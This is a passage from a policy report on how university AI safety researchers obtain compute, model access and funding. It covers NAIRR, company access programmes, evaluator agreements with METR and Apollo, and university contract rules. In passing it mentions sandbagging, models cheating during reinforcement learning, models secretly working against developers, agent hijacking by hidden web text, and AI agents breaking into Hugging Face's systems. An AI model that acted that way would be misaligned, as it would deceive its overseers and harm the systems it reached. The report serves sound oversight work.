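The 2024 figures in *$100K or 100 Days* can be used to price these. Reserving an Amazon machine with eight A100s for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour.

| | Four GPUs for 100 days | 1,000 GPUs for a week |
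|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 9,600 | 168,000 |
| Rental cost at $1.86 an hour | about $18,000 | about $312,000 |
| Time needed on four GPUs | 100 days | 1,750 days |

The price is two years old and assumes a five-year commitment, so a group that wanted 1,000 GPUs for one week would not get it. Buying a machine is cheaper for anyone who can keep it busy. An eight-GPU machine cost under $200,000, or about 57 cents per GPU-hour over five years of constant use, before electricity and staff.

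The larger run costs $312,000, about as much as the study of human participants that an interviewee in the last section had to abandon. A large grant could pay for one run, but training experiments usually fail a few times before they work. Without the money, the group would have to wait 1,750 days, nearly five years. By then its student would probably have left and the model would be obsolete.

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, took 1,000 GPUs about a day to train, which is close to the smaller run in the table. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could now train it in 100 days. They timed a few training steps on each machine and multiplied, so real runs might take longer. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, with about 350 million parameters. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days, and a safety experiment that compares two versions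 of it would take twice that.

### Which safety research fits on four GPUs

Theory fits easily. Research with human participants doesn't need many GPUs either, since most of the money goes on recruiting people.

Researchers who test a model through an API don't need GPUs at their university, because the model runs on the company's machines. They pay for the text sent and received, unless the company provides free credits. This makes frontier models cheap to study from the outside, and a group needs only a laptop to test for bias, dangerous advice or responses to manipulation.

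Interpretability research on open-weight models is limited mainly by memory. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte A100s. A 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a machine with eight A100s. Researchers can compress the parameters to make the model fit, but compression can change its behaviour slightly, which matters if they're studying that behaviour. Otherwise they have to link several machines, and 41% of respondents to the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* said their university's cluster couldn't do that.

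Fine-tuning needs more memory than running a model, because the computer also has to store the corrections it is making to each parameter, but it takes far less computing power than pre-training. Between 70% and 80% of the academics in the same survey used GPUs for tasks of this size, including fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. Model organisms of misalignment, the deliberately flawed models that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, are often small enough for a university to make by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

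Academics lack the computing power for reinforcement learning at frontier scale. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt can involve hours of work by an AI agent, and it uses compute before the model has learned anything from it. Academics can do this with small open-weight models, but to find out whether a frontier model learns to cheat on its tests during such training, they need that model's parameters and a company's computers. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a funding call from a nonprofit, says that leading AI laboratories do most of the safety research on the largest models and that academics are underused.

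A well-run university group can do at least some of the work in every one of these categories except the last. That category includes several important questions, such as how deception or reward-seeking develops as a company trains its best model. More GPUs would help academics study the largest open-weight models, but to study closed models they would also need the company's permission.

### Public and nonprofit computing

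The main public scheme in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. NSF says more than 25 private-sector partners have taken part, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. University researchers who use NAIRR may therefore still be using computers or services that an AI company chose to provide.

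NSF counts over 800 research projects since NAIRR launched. The San Diego Supercomputer Center counts about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*), so some of the 900 used NAIRR for teaching.

In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award doesn't pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's grants listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if all the money went to computing time at $1.86 per GPU-hour, it would cover about 112 runs like the week-long, 1,000-GPU one in the table.

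NSF plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs that follow a similar model. Its money will fund coordination, teacher training and workforce development, while the universities, businesses, foundations and local governments in each partnership have to find the technology themselves, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports.

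Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that researchers at R1 universities, the American category for those that do the most research, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is expected because these universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers, but applying also takes time and staff that smaller universities often don't have. The figures end before NAIRR began, so they don't show whether it has reached a wider group.

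It is harder to find out how much of this goes to safety research. NAIRR specifically sought projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in its first call for applications, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that those projects included research on the safety of language models, but also a model for aquatic sciences and a way to identify agricultural pests. Neither NSF nor the San Diego centre breaks down the pilot's projects by field in its announcement of the operations centre.

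NSF's research grants provide a rough comparison. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, estimates that about 6% of NSF's AI funding each year goes to robustness and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness. These are shares of money rather than computing time, but if NAIRR's allocations are split similarly, a few dozen of its 800 projects would be on robustness or interpretability.

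Several smaller sources of computing power are meant for safety research or suit it well. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has run a GPU cluster that safety researchers can use for free. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led from Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect and alter the models' internal computations remotely. Many groups can therefore share one copy of a model that none of them has enough memory to run alone. In Britain, the government's AI Research Resource includes supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, and the Alignment Project offers compute to the researchers it funds.

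Besides scrutiny of large models, Besiroglu and colleagues want public computing to support open models for unprofitable problems such as neglected tropical diseases, and high-risk research that combines methods from different fields. In a general scheme like NAIRR, all of these uses compete for GPUs with every other science that needs them.

### When compute can do the research

The surveys treat researchers and compute as separate resources, but AI agents that can plan and run experiments would let a laboratory use compute to do researchers' work. Suppose an experiment takes eight GPU-hours. A university group with four GPUs can run 12 such experiments a day, about as many as a small team could design and interpret. A laboratory with 1,000 GPUs can run 3,000 a day, far more than any human team could follow. The shortage of people currently limits how much that laboratory can gain from running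 small experiments. If agents could design and interpret them, that limit would weaken and the laboratory could get much further ahead of the university group.

Agents could help academics too. A theorist can rent one through an API without buying any GPUs, and this may help a student working alone more than a company with hundreds of researchers. So agents would probably widen the gap more in experimental work than in theory. How much they widen it also depends on whether they can judge which results matter. If they can't, people will still have to read the 3,000 results.

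### Doing more with less

Scarcity has arguably been good for academic research. Allen and Taufer write that academics have often turned limited resources into ideas that others later scaled up. A group without enough computing power to repeat a company's method has to find a more efficient one, which is useful to everybody.

The developers of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. With ordinary settings, four A100 GPUs would need 41 days to repeat this. Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University tested combinations of existing techniques for saving time and memory. One technique discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. This frees memory, so the GPU can process more examples at once, which sometimes saves more time than the recalculation takes. The best combination cut the estimated training time to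 18 days without changing the model's design or training recipe. Other groups can use the researchers' software to find the best settings for their own models.

Combining these techniques with newer hardware cut the compute needed by a factor of three on average across the models tested. This is a big saving for a university, but the compute used to train notable models doubles every five or six months, so the largest companies, which can also use these techniques, increase their compute threefold in about eight to ten months.

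Academics don't always need to match companies' computing power, though. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to the mathematical objective used in training. More controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that universities are the best place for such experiments, in which researchers train several models that differ in only one respect. Models with a billion parameters may be large enough for many of these experiments, and a group that can train one in 18 days can compare five versions in three months.

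## What access programmes and assessor agreements allow

The developer of a closed model decides how much of the model a university group can see, for how long, and sometimes what the group can publish, however many GPUs the group has. Most researchers use closed models as ordinary customers. Academics can also apply to use them for free, and since October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have given a few outside organisations access to their internal systems.

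### Credits and seats

The access programmes mostly give academics free or cheaper use of products that anyone can buy. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, looked for programmes that offered AI models or computing power to academics on 19 September 2026. Lavinda found 15, but excluded three whose deadlines had passed and two whose pages didn't mention AI. Of the remaining ten, Anthropic runs four and OpenAI runs two.

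| Programme | What researchers get | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | Not stated |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits for a project | Not stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk uses |

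With credits, a researcher can run a program that sends a model thousands of test questions and records the answers. A seat is an account for one person, which is more useful for working with a model than for studying it. Judging by their names, three of Anthropic's four programmes are for scientists in general or for biologists. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, but these can go to biologists who use Claude to plan experiments as well as to safety researchers.

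Researchers who want deeper access have had to look elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had released the parameters of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had released those of less capable models. OpenAI let any customer fine-tune some of its models, the kind of access that the study of emergent misalignment relied on. For Anthropic, the indicator listed only Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had received employee-level access.

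### Between the award and the research

Lavinda scored the ten programmes on ten points, including who can apply, how long access lasts, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how the programme measures success. Lavinda initially guessed that the programmes would require many things of an applicant's university that the eligibility rules didn't mention, but found only three such requirements across all ten. Nine programmes stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution.

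The terms are much vaguer about what happens after an award. Six programmes don't state how long access lasts, and seven have no measure of whether anyone uses it or produces anything with it. A company can therefore announce thousands of seats without knowing how many researchers have logged in. Lavinda recommends that programmes report the share of awards that recipients use and how long they take to start.

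Lavinda also describes one award, a 25-seat workspace under Anthropic's plan for scientists. Anthropic's terms allowed the head of a research group to add its members. But the university, which the paper doesn't name, required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and who would have to approve this. The system created a ticket, but nobody had replied 18 days later or by the time the paper came out. If the plan's 365 days had already begun, the first 18 days of waiting used up about 5% of them.

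The paper's evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others. Two AI-assisted passes scored the programmes. They agreed completely on duration, which anyone can check by reading the page. They agreed for only six of the ten programmes on who is responsible, and the number of programmes that leave this unstated was five in one pass and seven in the other. They agreed for only five on whether an awardee could start the intended work without further action by the university. One pass counted 54 eligibility conditions and the other 37. Even complete agreement may mean little if both passes used the same AI model, because they could make the same mistakes.

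The 18-day wait happened at one university, and the applicant both reported it and supplied the date of the request. We can't tell from this case how common such delays are, but it shows that a company's consent may not be enough, and that two academics with identical awards can end up with very different access if only one of their universities has a working approval process.

### Three levels of access

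Even an award that works on the first day may not give a safety researcher enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model could help with harms such as a biological attack. Each level sets what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have.

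| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Outputs and written reasoning before release, from several versions, including one without training to refuse harmful requests | Level 1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible next words | Level 2, plus a full view of internal computations and freedom to design new training objectives |
| Information | The standing instructions given to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, a description of its safeguards | Level 1, plus how the company ran its own tests | Level 2, plus a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports |
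| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Research it permits | Finding obvious dangerous abilities | Measuring rare behaviour, and finding what the model can do after more training | Interpretability, and looking for hidden abilities |

An academic with free credits usually has less than Level 1 access. The model is already on sale, its safeguards are on, and the company may limit how many requests each user can send. If the model refuses to answer, the researcher can't easily tell whether it is unable to answer or has been trained not to.

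Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in every 1,000 tries. A researcher who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Level 2 access also shows the probabilities of the possible next words, so the researcher can find the 0.001 after one try.

Level 3 is the first level that allows interpretability research, which might help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model's answers would look like those of a weaker model, but its internal computations might reveal the sandbagging. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had used interpretability methods on open-weight models, but apparently never on a closed one.

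Charnock and colleagues also use their three levels to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, for which it recognises three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to their levels, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. The code is more precise about time, and treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

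Evaluators have often had little time to test models before release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but usually in a hurry. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the times given in companies' and evaluators' reports. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release. A week is enough time to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from a bug in the evaluators' own code.

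Companies have reasons to be careful. An outsider who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Evaluators must also guard against attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its API keys and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. They think frontier companies could offer Level 2 today.

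### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation have to accept the same terms as every other customer. If a university group sends a chatbot thousands of requests for dangerous advice to measure how often it refuses, the company may mistake the account for a criminal's and close it. The researchers may also worry about being sued.

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* indicates the legal risks, because it lists claims the company promises not to make, a commitment called a *safe harbour*. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised not to sue good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical controls. It also waived any of its own terms that would interfere with their work.

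To qualify, researchers had to test only the systems OpenAI listed, use only their own accounts unless OpenAI allowed otherwise, and keep the details of any flaw secret until the company's security team agreed to their release. OpenAI aimed to give permission within 90 days. The policy was written for people looking for security flaws. It's much less clear that it would protect someone who measures whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because that work doesn't involve breaking into a system.

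In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed a wider safe harbour for people who test models in the public interest. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The technical commitment matters because suspending an account takes a company almost no effort and can end a project in a day, whereas lawsuits are slow and public.

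OpenAI has since offered to pay for some safety findings that don't count as security flaws. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a bounty programme that accepts, for example, reports of hidden text on a web page taking control of an AI agent. The agent has to misbehave in at least half of the attempts, so a failure that happens one time in ten doesn't qualify, although it could affect many people if millions use the agent. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its rules. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some jailbreaks, and researchers can apply to take part.

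Under the EU's code, as Charnock and colleagues read it, companies must give outside evaluators who monitor a model after its release a version with as few safeguards as possible, along with the model's written reasoning. No customer gets this much access, but the evaluators still need the company's permission.

OpenAI may also become stricter with the testers it does invite. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The next month, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. It said the review would cover how it decides whether to allow internet access or lower a model's safeguards for a test, how it monitors tests and when it stops them.

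### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

METR had seen confidential material from Anthropic before their 2026 agreement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

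The new arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), goes much further. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

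METR will publish its own findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers can therefore learn of disagreements that would stay hidden if the report never appeared.

These terms followed a dispute over publication. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it and also help an evaluator explain why it misbehaves.

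Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

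### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. Later that month, OpenAI set out principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

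OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the project. These can include source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do with these resources.

| Assessor | What it will study | What OpenAI provides |
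|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | Checkpoints, samples of what the model did during training and testing, monitoring records |
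| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | Access to model internals |

METR's project examines reinforcement learning at frontier scale, which academics can't reproduce, and may show whether a frontier model learned to cheat during that training. But the assessment covers only one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire may be the first outside group to use interpretability methods inside a closed frontier model. This is Level 3 access, which nobody seemed to have in January.

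Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, roughly 500 working days in total, and publish two reports. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had far less time, with three researchers on site for six days. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

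OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo quotes these terms in its announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length.

Apollo faces tighter rules on what OpenAI's employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the system's records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. OpenAI also has to approve the employees Apollo talks to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo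 has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for assessments of this kind, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

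Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the approval power matters regardless, because a company that can reject individuals can keep out its best-informed critics. Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors whose investigations will be valuable, but that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

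This dispute also shows that the three levels of access leave out conversations with employees. The levels were designed for testing a model, so they cover probabilities, training data and working days. An assessor could have Level 3 access to a model and still not learn that the company had ignored a warning about it.

### Who pays, and who can end it

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its other research and engineering. METR can afford to refuse payment because it has other funders. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, more than four times what CHAI had received from Open Philanthropy by 2022.

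Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs companies to give it access. It could study the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's involvement because anyone can download them. But if Anthropic didn't like a report, it could offer METR less access next time, and METR couldn't get the same information anywhere else.

Press coverage of the other agreements doesn't mention fees. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Goodfire's independence is harder to judge than METR's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI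 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Neither company has said clearly in public who can end an agreement early. Apollo's assessment is planned to last four months, and OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for settling disputes. Both companies have also linked their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged in September to work with independent assessors. A company that cut off an assessor would have to explain itself. But the assessors work on the company's premises and systems, so in practice the company could stop their work immediately and argue about the contract later.

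### Where this leaves universities

Neither company has named a university among its assessors. Academics can get something close to Level 3 access to an open-weight model by downloading it, though usually without the training information that Level 3 includes. They still usually access closed frontier models through free credits and paid accounts.

Some of the reasons are practical. An assessor has to send several experienced people to a company for months, but professors have classes to teach and doctoral students need results they can publish. A student could spend a year on evidence that a company then removes from the thesis. Anthropic's rule on financial dependence could also exclude a group that relies on the company's grants, or a professor who works there part-time.

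Universities could probably manage narrower reviews like SecureBio's. One professor and two postdoctoral researchers could examine a single chapter of a risk report, but for a review of that kind Anthropic would have to approve anything they published. For now, an academic who wants both METR's access and its freedom to publish would probably have to take leave and join METR.

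## What funding agreements say about project choice, publication and disclosure

SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's risk report. Many American universities would not let a professor accept that condition in a research contract, because their policies forbid giving a sponsor a veto over publication. Those policies don't treat all company money alike, and a professor's obligations to a company may differ greatly depending on whether the money came as a gift, a contract or a membership fee.

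### Gifts, contracts and memberships

Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) defines a gift as something given by a donor who expects nothing significant in return except recognition and use of the gift as the donor wished. A company can restrict its gift to a purpose, such as research on robustness, and Stanford must then spend it on that purpose. Changing the purpose requires the donor's agreement, or a court's if the donor can't be reached. A company can therefore use a gift to influence what is studied, but it gets no rights to the results and no say over publication.

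A sponsored research agreement commits the university to a detailed plan of work and a budget. It usually also sets out what the company receives, such as reports, data or rights to inventions. At MIT, sponsors can seek licences to inventions made by the university's researchers, ranging from exclusive commercial use to internal research only, according to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*. In safety research, the right to publish often matters more than patents, because no one else can use a test result that only the sponsor can read.

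Companies can also join a membership programme, in which several companies pay annual fees to support the work of several professors. The table compares Stanford's rules for the three forms, including those in *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982) and *Openness in Research* (1969), both since revised.

| | Gift | Sponsored research | Membership |
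|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the project | Researchers, within any purpose the donor set | The university and company agree a plan | Faculty, though members can make suggestions |
| What the company gets | Recognition and progress reports | Agreed reports, data or rights to results | Events and recruiting, but no special rights to results |
| Delay to publication | None | Usually up to 90 days | None for members' benefit; the public gets results on the same terms |
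| What others can find out | The donor may be anonymous if the gift isn't for a specified line of inquiry | The university must be free to disclose the contract's existence, sponsor, general subject and results | Members' names, benefits and fees, on a public website |

Gifts carry the fewest conditions, but they can be the hardest form of funding for outsiders to see. Stanford can accept an anonymous gift for general research, but it can't sign a research contract that hides a company's name.

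Company money is a small part of most American universities' research budgets. *Current U.S. University-Industry Partnerships* (Olliff and Patel, 2025), a draft paper written for a National Academies summit, puts it at about $6.2 billion in the 2023 financial year, or roughly 6% of the total, compared with 55% from the federal government. These figures cover all of science, and a single AI laboratory may depend on companies much more.

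### Review before publication

Nearly all sponsored research agreements contain a publication clause, according to *Contract Accord 3* (2019), guidance from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. The clause often lets the sponsor read a manuscript before the researchers submit it, so universities limit how long the review can take and what the sponsor can demand.

The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2021) rules out "publication restrictions that convey veto or censorship authority". A sponsor has up to 60 days to comment on a paper and check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential data, and up to 90 days to look for anything worth patenting, with a total limit of 90 days if it needs to do both. Arizona State University (ASU) allows 30 days for review.

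Stanford University allows a sponsor to delay publication for up to 90 days, but only if there is no reason at the start to expect the sponsor to try to suppress the paper or change its substance. A company that supplied confidential information can check whether a manuscript reveals it, but it must identify the exact sentences and can't delay the paper for any other reason. Apollo negotiated similar confidentiality terms with OpenAI.

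A 90-day publication delay can matter more in research on commercial AI models than in many other fields. A company might replace a new model before researchers who found a dangerous flaw in it are allowed to publish.

Another of Stanford's rules could block deeper access even if the company gave up all control over publication. Stanford treats a project as secret, and normally refuses to host it, if the confidential data are so central that a group member without access to them couldn't take part fully in the intellectual work. A study of a closed model's internal computations would probably count as secret, because the model being studied is itself confidential. METR's arrangement with Anthropic might therefore be impossible at Stanford, even though METR has a strong right to publish.

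Universities have both scholarly and legal reasons to refuse a sponsor a veto over publication. Suppose a company sponsors ten tests of its chatbot, and the chatbot fails five. With a veto, the company could allow only the five good results to be published. Every published paper might be accurate, but readers would think the chatbot had passed every test.

The legal reason is export control, because American rules can require a licence before anyone shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside an American laboratory. Fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). A sponsor can still review a paper, but only to stop researchers accidentally revealing confidential information it gave them, or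 to protect patents, provided the patent review delays publication only temporarily.

A right to approve the paper goes beyond this, and a university that accepted it would lose the exemption. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns that a private side deal between a professor and a sponsor has the same effect, even if the university's contract doesn't mention it. The university would then have to work out whether the research was controlled and which of its foreign students and staff could see it. Much safety research would probably not need a licence, but checking takes work, and ASU warns that losing the exemption could expose it to substantial penalties.

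The exemption also covers only what the research produces. Unpublished software that is subject to export rules remains subject to them when a company lends it to a university. A professor who received a closed model's parameters might therefore be free to publish the findings but still have to check which students could work with the model.

### Paying to join a safety centre

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of the university's engineering school, offers companies three levels of membership. The center's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists them at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000 a year. The lowest level mainly provides invitations to events and a place for the company's logo. The middle level adds involvement in one research theme and access to students for recruiting. Companies at the top level can take part in two themes and support a named scholar or research project. Members at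 the upper two levels can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000, according to the center's *Industry Affiliates Program*.

The centre tells prospective members that they will have "direct influence on research direction". It says top-level members work with faculty to define flagship projects that address the companies' most pressing safety problems. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford University's *Guidelines* for membership programmes, under which faculty must be free to choose their topics and methods. Membership fees go into a common pool, and no company can direct them to a particular professor. A company that wants a specific project is supposed to sign a sponsored research agreement.

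Both descriptions could be true. A self-driving truck company might tell professors how its vehicles fail, and the professors might then choose to study those failures. The rules allow this, and it could lead to more useful research than the professors would have done otherwise, but the company would still have influenced the choice of research question. The centre's document is a sales brochure, so we can't learn from it whether any member has changed a project.

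The centre lists the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, the consulting firm Accenture, and NRI as its current members. None of them builds frontier models. It names Ford, Siemens, IBM, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its other sponsors. Members can pay extra and ask for the money to support a certain area or professor, but the programme's director makes the final decision. The centre publishes all results that members fund.

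Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program* gives companies more direct control over some of their money. Members of this broader AI institute commit $5 million a year for three years and receive $800,000 to spend on research and memberships that fit their "priorities and corporate agendas".

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Companies can also pay into a government programme and leave the choice of projects to officials. NSF (2019) invited proposals for research on fairness in AI that it would fund jointly with Amazon. It planned six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million in the first year. NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

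NSF did not let Amazon take part in the reviews, watch them or receive the proposals. Until NSF had chosen the winners, Amazon got only summary figures, such as how many proposals had received each rating. Applicants submitted one budget and learned how the two funders would split it only after NSF had selected them.

Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the academics wanted them to, but were not to "attempt to control or direct the research". NSF told the academics not to share anything with Amazon that they didn't plan to share widely. The academics didn't have to use any software or computing that Amazon offered, but they had to budget for two meetings a year, one in Washington, D.C., and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

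These protections didn't cover the choice of subject, because Amazon and NSF had announced the programme together. Its stated goal was to contribute to "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted and deployed". A researcher who suspected that some systems shouldn't be deployed could still apply, but the call was written with wider acceptance of AI in mind. AIwire (2019) reported that the selection rules did little to reassure critics, who feared that Amazon, Facebook and Google were gaining too much influence over guidelines for fair AI.

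The money was also harder to trace than in an ordinary government grant. NSF paid its share through a grant and Amazon paid through its own contract or gift, so anyone checking a project's ownership and publication terms would need both documents. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that NSF's list of awards includes only its own share of each budget, so the amounts listed are less than the projects received.

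### A foundation pays into a public programme

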